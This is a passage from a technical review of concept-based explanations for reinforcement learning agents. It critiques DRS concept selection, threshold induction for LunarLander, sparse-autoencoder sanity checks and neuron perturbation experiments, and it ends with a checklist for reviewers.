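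A separate theorem states that DRS finds the set with the smallest possible abstraction error. The theorem assumes that ρ is 0, and its proof relies on the ordering constraint. In the experiments, Raman and colleagues set ρ to 0.75 and dropped the constraint, so the theorem does not cover the version that produced their results.

The two versions can differ. Suppose, for example, that there are four states and DRS may select only one of two concepts, F and G.

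| State | Value of action 1 | Value of action 2 | F | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 13 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 8 | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 8 | 9 | 0 | 0 |

F groups A with B, at a distance of 10, and C with D, at a distance of 0, so the sum and the abstraction error are both 10. G groups A with C and B with D, both at a distance of 7, so the sum is 14 and the error is 7. With the ordering constraint and ρ = 0, DRS selects G, which has the smaller error, but without the constraint it selects F.

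Yet F is the better choice because it separates the states that need action 1 from those that need action 2. If each game lasts one step, a policy that uses F loses nothing, while the best policy that uses G loses one point in two of the four states. Losing the theorem therefore matters little in practice. Raman and colleagues found that restoring the constraint made the results worse in CartPole. The performance bound still holds for whatever set DRS selects, but that set may not have the smallest ε.

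Another of their theorems, about corrections by a user, assumes that with perfect concept values, a set with a smaller abstraction error always allows a policy at least as good as a set with a larger error does. The example contradicts this assumption too, because G has the smaller error but the worse policy.

### Results with agents

Raman and colleagues compared DRS with three simpler methods. One picks concepts at random. Another gives priority to concepts whose values vary most across states. The third, called greedy, gives priority to concepts that split the states so that action values vary least on either side. In the main tests, each method could select a quarter of the bank. The second column below shows how much more normalized reward DRS earned than the best of the three when concept values were perfect. The third column shows its advantage over all alternatives when networks predicted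 the concepts from images and a simulated user then corrected half of them.

| Environment | Perfect concept values | After correcting half the concepts |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 159% more | 40% more |
| MiniGrid | 28% more | 87% more |
| Boxing | 5% more | 0.5% more |
| Glucose | 44% more | not tested |
| Pong | not the best method | 4% more |

MiniGrid is a small grid world with a key and a door, and Glucose is a simulator in which the agent chooses insulin doses for a patient with diabetes.

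The percentages are large partly because the baselines are weak. In MiniGrid, the bank seems to contain one concept for "door open" and another for "door not open". Either one makes the other redundant, but they have exactly the same variance and leave the same variation in the action values. According to the paper's appendix, greedy scores each concept separately and then sorts them, so greedy and the variance method will both tend to pick such pairs together and waste some of their selections. DRS avoids the second concept of a pair because it adds nothing to the first. A stronger baseline would pick concepts one at a time, taking earlier picks into account.

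Still, the concepts that DRS selected in MiniGrid make sense. It chose 11 of 44, including three of the four for the direction the agent faces. The fourth would have added nothing, since it can be inferred from the other three. The variance and greedy methods selected no direction concepts, although an agent that can only move forwards and turn needs to know which way it faces.

Pong is the odd case because DRS did poorly there with perfect concept values but matched the best possible reward when networks predicted the concepts from images. Raman and colleagues suggest that DRS's concepts make better use of uncertainty. This may be because the networks give the policy a graded score instead of a 0 or a 1. A score for "the ball is above the middle" may also indicate how far above the middle the ball is, which a yes-or-no value can't. If so, the policy receives more information than the concept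 names suggest and can distinguish between states that have the same pattern of zeros and ones. Rounding the scores before they reach the policy would test this.

DRS also had the highest reward before any correction, so the results on corrections are better evidence about the selected sets than about the value of correcting them. In CartPole, correcting half of its concepts raised its reward by only 7 percent, and correcting three quarters by 30 percent. The simulated user was always right and corrected a random selection of concepts. A real user would make mistakes, but could also focus on the concepts that matter most at that moment.

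Although the selected concepts have names, the rule that turns them into actions is hard to read. In Pong, the rule is a neural network with two hidden layers of 256 units each, and unlike in SCoBots, no decision tree imitates it.

### The comparison with manual selection

Raman and colleagues report that DRS can recover sets of concepts that people selected. Their evidence comes from classifying bird species in photographs, a task with no agent or actions. Earlier researchers had selected 112 of the dataset's 312 concepts by hand. DRS selected the same 112, and with only 80 concepts its accuracy was within 0.6 percent of the manual set's.

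The variance method, which doesn't use the species, also selected the same 112 concepts. This suggests that the manual set favours concepts that are neither very rare nor very common. It also means the match doesn't show that separating states by their consequences reproduces expert judgement. A more relevant test would be to have several experts choose 11 of the 44 concepts in MiniGrid, and to compare the policies trained on their choices with those from DRS.

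People also supplied the features in every concept bank for agents. For Pong, they chose the positions and speeds of the ball and paddles and the offsets between them, and dividing these into ranges gave 228 concepts. For Glucose, they also set the thresholds by hand, based on the range and meaning of each variable. DRS can discard a badly placed threshold but can't adjust it.

DRS can also fail to detect that a threshold is missing. To save computation, it first merges all sampled states that agree on every concept in the bank. If the bank divides blood sugar at 100 and 140 but the agent changes its dose at 120, DRS merges states at 110 and 130 that agree on everything else, and never compares them. It would be useful to compute the largest Q-distance between states that agree on the whole bank before selecting concepts. No subset can have a smaller abstraction error than this distance,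 so a large value means that the bank needs more concepts.

### Hand-written propositions for LunarLander

LunarLander allows a more direct comparison between human and induced concepts. *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction* (Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez, 2021) defines six yes-or-no propositions for it, based on the heuristic function in OpenAI's code for the environment. The table lists them beside the thresholds from Jiang and colleagues, on the environment's own scale.

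| Hand-written proposition | Closest induced concepts | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| unsafe angle | θ ≤ −0.08 or θ > 0.13 | the induced limits are uneven |
| left inclination | none | no induced cut at an upright position |
| right inclination | none | no induced cut at an upright position |
| lands too rapidly | vy ≤ −0.66 and y ≤ 0.52 | the induced version needs a formula |
| leg ground contact | left leg or right leg on the ground | little, if either leg is enough |
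| motors shut down | none | no state variable records the engines |

The induced cuts on the angle are at −0.08, 0.07 and 0.13 radians. One interval therefore runs from about 4.6 degrees on one side to 4 degrees on the other, and no induced concept distinguishes a slight left tilt from a slight right tilt, as one would expect when mirror-image states have equal values. The hand-written list makes the distinction because the people who wrote it knew that the two sides call for different engines.

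This list has gaps too, because nothing in it describes height alone or horizontal position. A craft far to the left of the pad and one directly above it can have the same six values, although they need to move differently. The gaps mattered less to Delgrange and colleagues, who used the propositions to label states for formal verification and had a neural network learn a much finer partition, with up to 65,536 (2¹⁶) abstract states.

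In the first version of their paper, from February 2025, Jiang and colleagues defined the atomic concepts by hand, as intervals of position, velocity and angle. In the later version, they instead derived the thresholds from the value function and criticized manual ones as subjective. The search for neuron formulas works with either set of concepts, so one could run it on the same network with each set, keeping the number of concepts equal, and compare the scores on new states. Better scores for the induced thresholds would support the criticism.

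### Choosing between the two

Inducing concepts automatically saves some work, but leaves much to be done afterwards. When people build the concept set, an expert has to define the concepts before training and may have to label thousands of images. A program can find thresholds in LunarLander without these definitions or labels, but someone must then name the intervals and test the names. For agents that act on images, human-built sets usually take more work than induced ones, and LICORICE reduces only part of that work.

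An expert's list covers what the expert thinks the task requires, which may differ from what the agent uses. In Pong, for example, a sensible list could include the ball and the agent's own paddle but leave out the opponent's. Training a new policy on this list would prevent it from relying on the opponent's paddle as a shortcut. But using the list to explain an existing agent would hide the shortcut, because the opponent's paddle follows the ball and the explanation would credit the ball. Induced concepts are more likely to reveal such a cue, provided that the signal used to induce them reflects it. Value-based thresholds can also miss distinctions the agent makes, as the tilts in LunarLander show.

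Concepts built by people are usually easier to understand individually, but an explanation made from them can still be hard to follow. The full-text explanations from Das and colleagues used only expert concepts, but LunarLander players still needed a shorter version. The size of a concept set also matters. Ye and colleagues describe Pong with seven readable concepts, which become 1,848 when each must be a yes-or-no property.

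Users can correct human-built concepts more easily than learned ones. Anyone watching the robots play tag can work out which opponent is in range and enter the right value. A user can't do this for a sparse autoencoder feature unless someone has first established what it means. This advantage exists only in concept-based policies, because changing a label in a post-hoc explanation doesn't affect the agent.

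Human-built sets are also more stable, since the definition of "unsafe angle" stays the same when the agent trains further or the sample of flights changes, which makes them better for comparing two agents. But different experts may write different lists. For LunarLander, Das and colleagues included horizontal position and fuel, while Delgrange and colleagues included neither. The set selected by DRS can also vary, and Raman and colleagues warn that in CartPole even small differences in it can greatly affect the policy's performance.

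The two approaches can be combined. People could supply the features, including relations such as the distance between two objects, and the agent's advantages could determine where to cut them. DRS could then select concepts from the resulting bank, and people would name only those it keeps. For LunarLander, the bank should include a cut near an upright position if the agent fires different engines on either side of it, and DRS would be more likely to keep that cut where the two engines differ clearly in value.

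## Checking that the concepts explain the policy

A reviewer can run the same checks on any set of concepts, whether a person or a program built it. The checks that need only recorded states and the agent's network take the least effort, so they should come first. Studies with people should come last, because people may find a false explanation convincing. *XRL-Bench* (2024), a benchmark for explanation methods, warns that relying too heavily on human evaluation can shift attention to how persuasive an explanation is.

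### Predicting the action from the concepts

To measure fidelity, the reviewer sets aside whole flights or games that were not used to induce the concepts. In the rest, the reviewer records the agent's most common action in each abstract state, meaning each pattern of zeros and ones. For each held-out state, the reviewer predicts the most common action for its pattern, or the most common action overall if the pattern is new. Setting aside single states would make the test too easy, because nearly every one would have an almost identical neighbour among the rest.

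The accuracy of these predictions means little until one knows how well a trivial rule would do. The simplest rule always predicts the commonest action, and the useful figure is the share of the remaining errors that the concepts remove:

share of the gap closed = (accuracy − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

Suppose the most common action covers 55 percent of the held-out states and the concepts predict 82 percent correctly. The concepts then improve on always guessing that action by 27 of a possible 45 points, or 60 percent. The 49.0 percent that Terra and colleagues reported for their LunarLander texts is hard to judge without this baseline. If the most common action covered 45 percent of the states, their rules would gain only 4 of a possible 55 points.

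Another trivial rule is to predict that the agent repeats its last action. If the agent does so in 80 percent of steps, this rule is 80 percent accurate but explains nothing, so accuracy on the steps where the action changes is worth reporting separately. It also helps to train a predictor on the full state variables. If that predictor reaches 90 percent accuracy, the concepts have kept 27 of the 35 points that this kind of predictor can gain from the state.

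Accuracy also weights all errors equally. Suppose two explanations each predict the agent's action correctly in 820 of 1,000 states. The first makes 180 errors, all in states where the agent estimates that the predicted action is 0.2 points worse than its own choice. The second makes 170 such errors and 10 in which it misses a braking manoeuvre worth 60 points. The average loss per state is 0.036 points for the first and 0.634 for the second. Using the predictions to choose the agent's actions is a harsher test, because early errors lead to unfamiliar states.

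Jiang and colleagues report no test of this kind, though their formulas would allow one. For each state, a researcher could replace each neuron's activation with its average over all states where its formula has the same truth value, then compute the action values. If the agent still chose the same actions, the formulas would capture most of the information the last layer passes on.

Concepts can predict a policy's actions with high fidelity even if the policy doesn't use them. For example, if a lander's altitude and speed always change together, altitude can predict the actions of a policy that responds only to speed. Low fidelity is more conclusive, because concepts that can't predict the policy's actions on new flights can't fully explain them.

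### Stability across samples and seeds

The next check is to repeat the induction and see whether it produces the same concepts. Different samples of flights by one agent should give similar concepts, and any differences are due to the sample or the method. Concepts from two agents trained with different random seeds may also differ because the agents learned different things, so it is best to vary the sample first and the agent afterwards. To compare two runs, one can match each concept with its closest counterpart and compute Cohen's kappa between them on the same held-out states.

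Luss and colleagues made a comparison of this sort in their small Pacman game. They removed three random pieces of food from the starting board and recomputed the strategic state. Pacman's position in it moved by 0.63 squares on average. When they raised N, the number of steps the method looks ahead, from 3 to 6, it moved by 1.14 squares. Pacman can get at most three squares away in three steps, so these shifts are larger than they seem. Comparing them with the distance between two randomly chosen states from the same neighbourhood would show how much stability the method adds.

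Features from sparse autoencoders are unstable across training runs, and the scores used to evaluate them can be noisy. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) cites a finding by Paulo and Belrose that retraining an autoencoder with a different seed reproduces only about 30 percent of its features. Chanin also computed each score in a standard test suite five times on one unchanged autoencoder. Some scores varied by 0.2 percent, but one that averaged 0.094 varied so much that two single runs would have to differ by 0.083 for the difference to be meaningful.

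Chanin also trained four variants of an autoencoder with three seeds each. On several scores, the best variant differed for each seed, so someone who trained each variant only once would have chosen a variant largely by chance. All of these autoencoders were trained on activations from language models, so the numbers may differ for agents, but a concept that appears under only one seed is poor evidence in either case.

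### Random controls

A concept set can also be stable and predictive for reasons unrelated to how the method chose it. For intervals, a control is to place the same number of cuts at random. Suppose the induced thresholds predict 82 percent of actions, random ones predict 78 percent on average, and the baseline is 55 percent. Random cuts then account for 23 of the 27 points above the baseline, and the method's choice of thresholds adds only 4. For groups of whole states, the control can use random centres.

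Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built such controls for autoencoders trained on language model activations. In two controls, they froze part of the autoencoder at random values, either the feature directions or the weights that decide when a feature is active, and trained the rest. In a third, they trained the directions too, but kept each one at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. The table gives their scores for the controls and for fully trained autoencoders.

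| Test | Controls | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction (share of variance) | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Automatic rating of interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Predicting known concepts from a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing activations to change the output | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The third control is less random than it sounds, because its directions still have considerable room to learn. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a direction can keep a cosine of 0.8 with its random start and still reach 0.6 with almost any other direction. Even so, a good score on these tests is not enough to show that an autoencoder found the features the network uses.

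In a second experiment, Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations from 3,200 known features, most of them rare. Three of the four types of autoencoder tested reconstructed 71 percent of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features, nearly all of them among the most frequent. Autoencoders used to explain an agent could therefore miss the rare conditions in which it fails.

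A control with a known right answer can also show that a score is faulty. Chanin included an ideal autoencoder built from the true features, and one standard score ranked it below 11 of 35 trained ones. Another score fell during training. The equivalent for agents would be a hand-written lander controller that brakes at a known speed. If a method can't recover that speed from the controller's flights, we have little reason to trust the thresholds it finds for a neural network.

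An untrained network used as a control for neuron formulas should receive the trained agent's recorded states. An untrained lander soon crashes, so comparing the trained network with an untrained one on the latter's own flights would mix the effect of training with the effect of different states. Formulas that are always true need a separate baseline because of the base-rate problem.

### What the perturbation experiments show

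None of these checks changes the agent or its state, so Jiang and colleagues altered individual state variables and recorded the effect on a neuron and on the agent's choice. In LunarLander they chose neuron 5, which contributes most to firing the left engine. Its formula depends mainly on whether the craft's horizontal position exceeds 0.23. They also tested three neurons in Blackjack, always with hands that had no usable ace.

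| Neuron | Change to the state | Neuron's value | Agent's action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (LunarLander) | x from 0.27 to −0.24 | 4.00 → −4.48 | left engine → main engine |
| 28 (Blackjack) | player's sum from 20 to 14, dealer shows 9 | 2.04 → −1.03 | stick → hit |
| 13 (Blackjack) | player's sum from 6 to 17, dealer shows 9 | 2.04 → −6.89 | hit → stick |
| 17 (Blackjack) | dealer's card from 9 to 5, player's sum 15 | 1.07 → −0.92 | hit → stick |

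The negative values must be from before the ReLU step, so each neuron's output drops to 0. Jiang and colleagues conclude that their explanations are causal, not just correlational, and that the method extracts the agent's true decision logic.

The lander experiment changed only the horizontal position x, so x does affect the choice of engine in that state. But x feeds into the first layer and can affect every neuron in the network from there, so the experiment doesn't isolate neuron 5, which the claim is about. For example, neuron 9's formula becomes true when the craft is left of −0.02 and not near the top of the screen. Neuron 9 may well have switched on as neuron 5 switched off, and either change could have contributed to the new choice of engine.

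The step is also too large to show which cut matters, because it takes the craft through all four position intervals, past the cuts at 0.23, 0.12 and −0.02. If the neuron's value falls in a straight line between the two measurements, it reaches 0 at about x = 0.03, far from the concept's edge at 0.23. The true curve may not be straight, so the switch could be almost anywhere between the two measurements.

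Moving the craft can also turn a drift towards the pad into a drift away from it. The main engine may then be the right choice at −0.24 because the craft is drifting away, rather than because it is on the left. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, call a change "fat-hand" if it unintentionally alters other relevant aspects of the situation, such as teleporting the agent to a new position.

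In Blackjack, any competent player would make the same changes of action. A good player sticks on 20 and hits on 14 against a 9, hits on 6 and sticks on 17, and hits on 15 against a 9 but sticks against a 5. An agent that plays well would therefore pass this part of the test whichever neuron the researcher had picked. The neurons also switch off, which is slightly more informative, but this was expected too because the formulas already matched them in most states.

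Four hand-picked states also can't show how often the predictions hold. Atrey and colleagues found a similar problem in work on saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that matter most to a network. Of 46 claims about agents that rested on such maps, only 3 came with more direct experimental evidence. They recommend writing each claim as a prediction that an experiment could refute. For neuron 5, the prediction might be: "In most states where the craft is just to the right of 0.23, moving it just to the left of 0.23 switches the neuron off and lowers the policy's preference for the left engine."

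### Crossing one boundary at a time

A better version of the lander experiment takes many recorded states close to a threshold and moves each one a short way across it, leaving the other variables alone. It then makes steps of the same length that stay inside an interval. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Step in x | Crosses the cut at 0.23 | States tested | Agent changes engine |
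|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 → 0.21 | yes | 200 | 24 |
| 0.31 → 0.27 | no | 200 | 6 |
| 0.19 → 0.15 | no | 200 | 7 |

The agent changes which engine it fires in 12 percent of states when the step crosses the cut and in about 3 percent when it doesn't, so the cut marks something that matters to its choices. If all three rates were about 12 percent, the agent would be sensitive to position, but the cut at 0.23 would have no special role. Since a short step seldom changes the action, it also helps to record how much each action's advantage changes.

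Value-based thresholds could easily fail this test. If V rises steadily along a variable and the states are evenly spread, the procedure still makes its first cut in the middle, even though V changes no faster there than elsewhere. Such a threshold can be convenient for rounding off a number, but it doesn't reflect a distinction the agent makes. Since V and the choice of action can change at different places, the test should measure both.

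Large changes can still be useful if they keep the situation intact. Atrey and colleagues mirrored the bricks, ball and paddle in Breakout to test a popular claim that agents aim the ball at gaps in the wall of bricks. A saliency map had highlighted such a gap, but the highlighting around it did not keep the same pattern after mirroring. For a lander, the equivalent is to mirror the whole state, as in the test for lopsided thresholds. A craft approaching the pad still approaches it after mirroring. If the agent corrects for being on the right, it should make the opposite correction in the mirrored state.

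### Setting a neuron's activation directly

To test neuron 5 itself, a researcher has to change its activation without changing the state. With the craft at 0.27, the researcher would set the activation to 0 and check whether the agent still fires the left engine. With the craft at −0.24, the researcher would set it to 4.00 and check whether the agent fires the left engine again. Jiang and colleagues report neither test.

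The figures given for the Blackjack neurons are enough to estimate the effect of silencing one. These neurons are in the last hidden layer, so silencing one removes exactly its activation times its weights from the two action values. With an activation of 2.04, neuron 28 adds 0.37 × 2.04 = 0.75 to the value of sticking and 0.16 × 2.04 = 0.33 to the value of hitting, a net push of 0.43 towards sticking before rounding. The next table compares such pushes with the gap between the two actions' values under the exact odds of the game. The agent plays almost perfectly, so its own gaps are probably similar.

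| Neuron and hand | Push from the neuron | Gap between the actions | Likely choice without the neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28, player has 20 against 9 | 0.43 towards sticking | sticking better by 1.61 | stick, as before |
| 13, player has 6 against 9 | 0.94 towards hitting | hitting better by 0.25 | changes to stick |
| 17, player has 15 against 9 | 0.13 towards hitting | hitting better by 0.07 | may change to stick |

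Silencing neuron 28 would therefore probably not make the agent hit on 20. The change from sticking to hitting in the perturbation experiment must come largely from other neurons that respond to the player's sum. But on a sum of 14 against a 9, hitting is better by only 0.11, so setting neuron 28 to 2.04 there would probably make the agent stick. Neuron 28 is one of several neurons that favour sticking on high sums, and it doesn't explain the decision on its own.

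Setting activations manually can put the network in a condition that no real hand produces. For example, neuron 13 lowers the estimate for sticking by 1.65. Sticking on 6 against a 9 is worth about −0.54, so without the neuron the estimate would be about 1.11, although the best possible result is 1. The action chosen in this condition is weak evidence about normal play. It is safer to reduce the activation in small steps, or to change all the neurons that normally switch together as a group.

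Interventions need random controls too, since Bush and colleagues' Sokoban agent sometimes took the longer path even when the intervention used random directions. The last row of the table from Korznikov and colleagues gives stronger evidence of this need, because their partly random features were as good as trained ones at changing a language model's output. For a neuron in an agent, a control could change other neurons by the same amount and compare how often the action changes.

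### Testing whether people understand the agent

An explanation that passes all these tests may still not be useful to people. Luss and colleagues therefore asked people to tell from an explanation whether a Pacman policy aimed to eat food or to hunt the ghost. Each participant answered "Eat", "Hunt" or "Unclear" to 20 questions. Ten questions showed groups of states and their strategic state, and ten showed rules from VIPER, a method that imitates the policy with a decision tree. The rules came with pictures of where Pacman, the ghost and the pill could be.

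Among the 32 responses left after removing 5 probable duplicates, participants identified the aim correctly more often with the strategic states than with the rules (p = 0.01). They also rated the strategic-state explanations higher for completeness, sufficiency, satisfaction and ease of understanding. They chose "Unclear" for fewer than 5 percent of the strategic-state explanations and more than 25 percent of the rules.

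Some of the difference in accuracy could come from these "Unclear" answers. Suppose people are right 80 percent of the time when they give a definite answer, whichever explanation they see. If "Unclear" counts as wrong, they would score about 76 percent with the strategic states and 60 percent with the rules. The study also had no group that saw randomly chosen game boards, so it doesn't show whether the selected states help more than any other boards would.

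More recent studies leave the main comparison open. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2026) compared diagrams of the order in which a team of agents completes its tasks with a set of abstract policy graphs like those of CAPS, one for each agent. The 20 participants answered on average 4.25 of 6 questions correctly with the diagrams and 3.1 with the graphs. But many of the questions concerned cooperation and task order, which only the diagrams show directly. Both types of summary also used human-defined features, so the study doesn't test induced concepts.

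Raman and colleagues write that their selected concepts improve human–AI collaboration, but they tested this with a simulated user. Vamshi and Yang compared prototypes against no explanation, and SySLLM's user study compared text with video clips. None of these studies gave one group induced concepts and another group human-built concepts for the same agent.

People's opinions of an explanation are a poor substitute for such a test. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Gyevnar and Towers, 2025) argues that ratings of confidence or understanding show what users think of an explanation, not whether it helps them. The first study by Boggess and colleagues supports this. Participants learned their scores before giving their ratings, yet they rated the diagrams significantly higher on only one of seven qualities.

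Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, found the same with 100 participants. They trained four Ms. Pacman agents, each with a different goal: eating dots, hunting ghosts, surviving, or losing a life as soon as possible. Participants had to identify an agent's goal using one of four kinds of explanation.

| Explanation | Correct answers |
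|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation from its training | 53.0% |
| Text and chart of the rewards it expects over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Text stating its next action | 28.7% |
| Saliency map | 22.5% |

People shown the expected rewards did better than the 25 percent they would get by guessing, mainly because only the agent whose goal was to lose a life had negative expected rewards. How well people thought they understood an explanation did not correlate with how often they were right. When they saw the description of the next action, their accuracy even fell as their confidence rose.

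These results also bear on the most common test in this field, in which people predict the agent's next action. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) asked participants for the agent's next move "according to the explanation". A correct answer shows that the explanation is clear, but participants can answer correctly even if the explanation is wrong about the agent. Comparing their predictions with what the agent does is a better test. Even then, someone who knows Blackjack can predict a good agent's moves without any explanation. A control group without explanations is therefore essential, and the test should include states in which the agent plays badly or unusually.

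People can also predict an agent's actions without knowing why it takes them, as the Ninja agent with its mushroom and wall illustrates, and they may want to know something other than its next action. In *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, 30 people wrote 240 explanations of how agents played StarCraft, most of which referred to a later action that the current one makes possible. Questions about goals, failures and altered situations cover more of what people mean by understanding than questions about the next action do. For example, *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) ran a randomized trial in which 70 participants had to find out which features of the surroundings had caused an agent to fail.

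### A checklist for reviewers

1. On held-out flights or games, how much of the gap above the commonest action do the concepts close, and how costly are the remaining errors?
2. Do the same concepts come back with other samples of flights, other seeds for the method, and other trained agents?
3. How much better do they do than random partitions, and than the same search on an untrained network?
4. Can the method recover the thresholds of a hand-written policy?
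5. Do small steps across a threshold have more effect than equal steps within an interval?
6. Does setting the activation directly change the action, and more often than the same change to other neurons?
7. Do people with the explanation predict the agent better than people without it, including in altered situations and where the agent fails?
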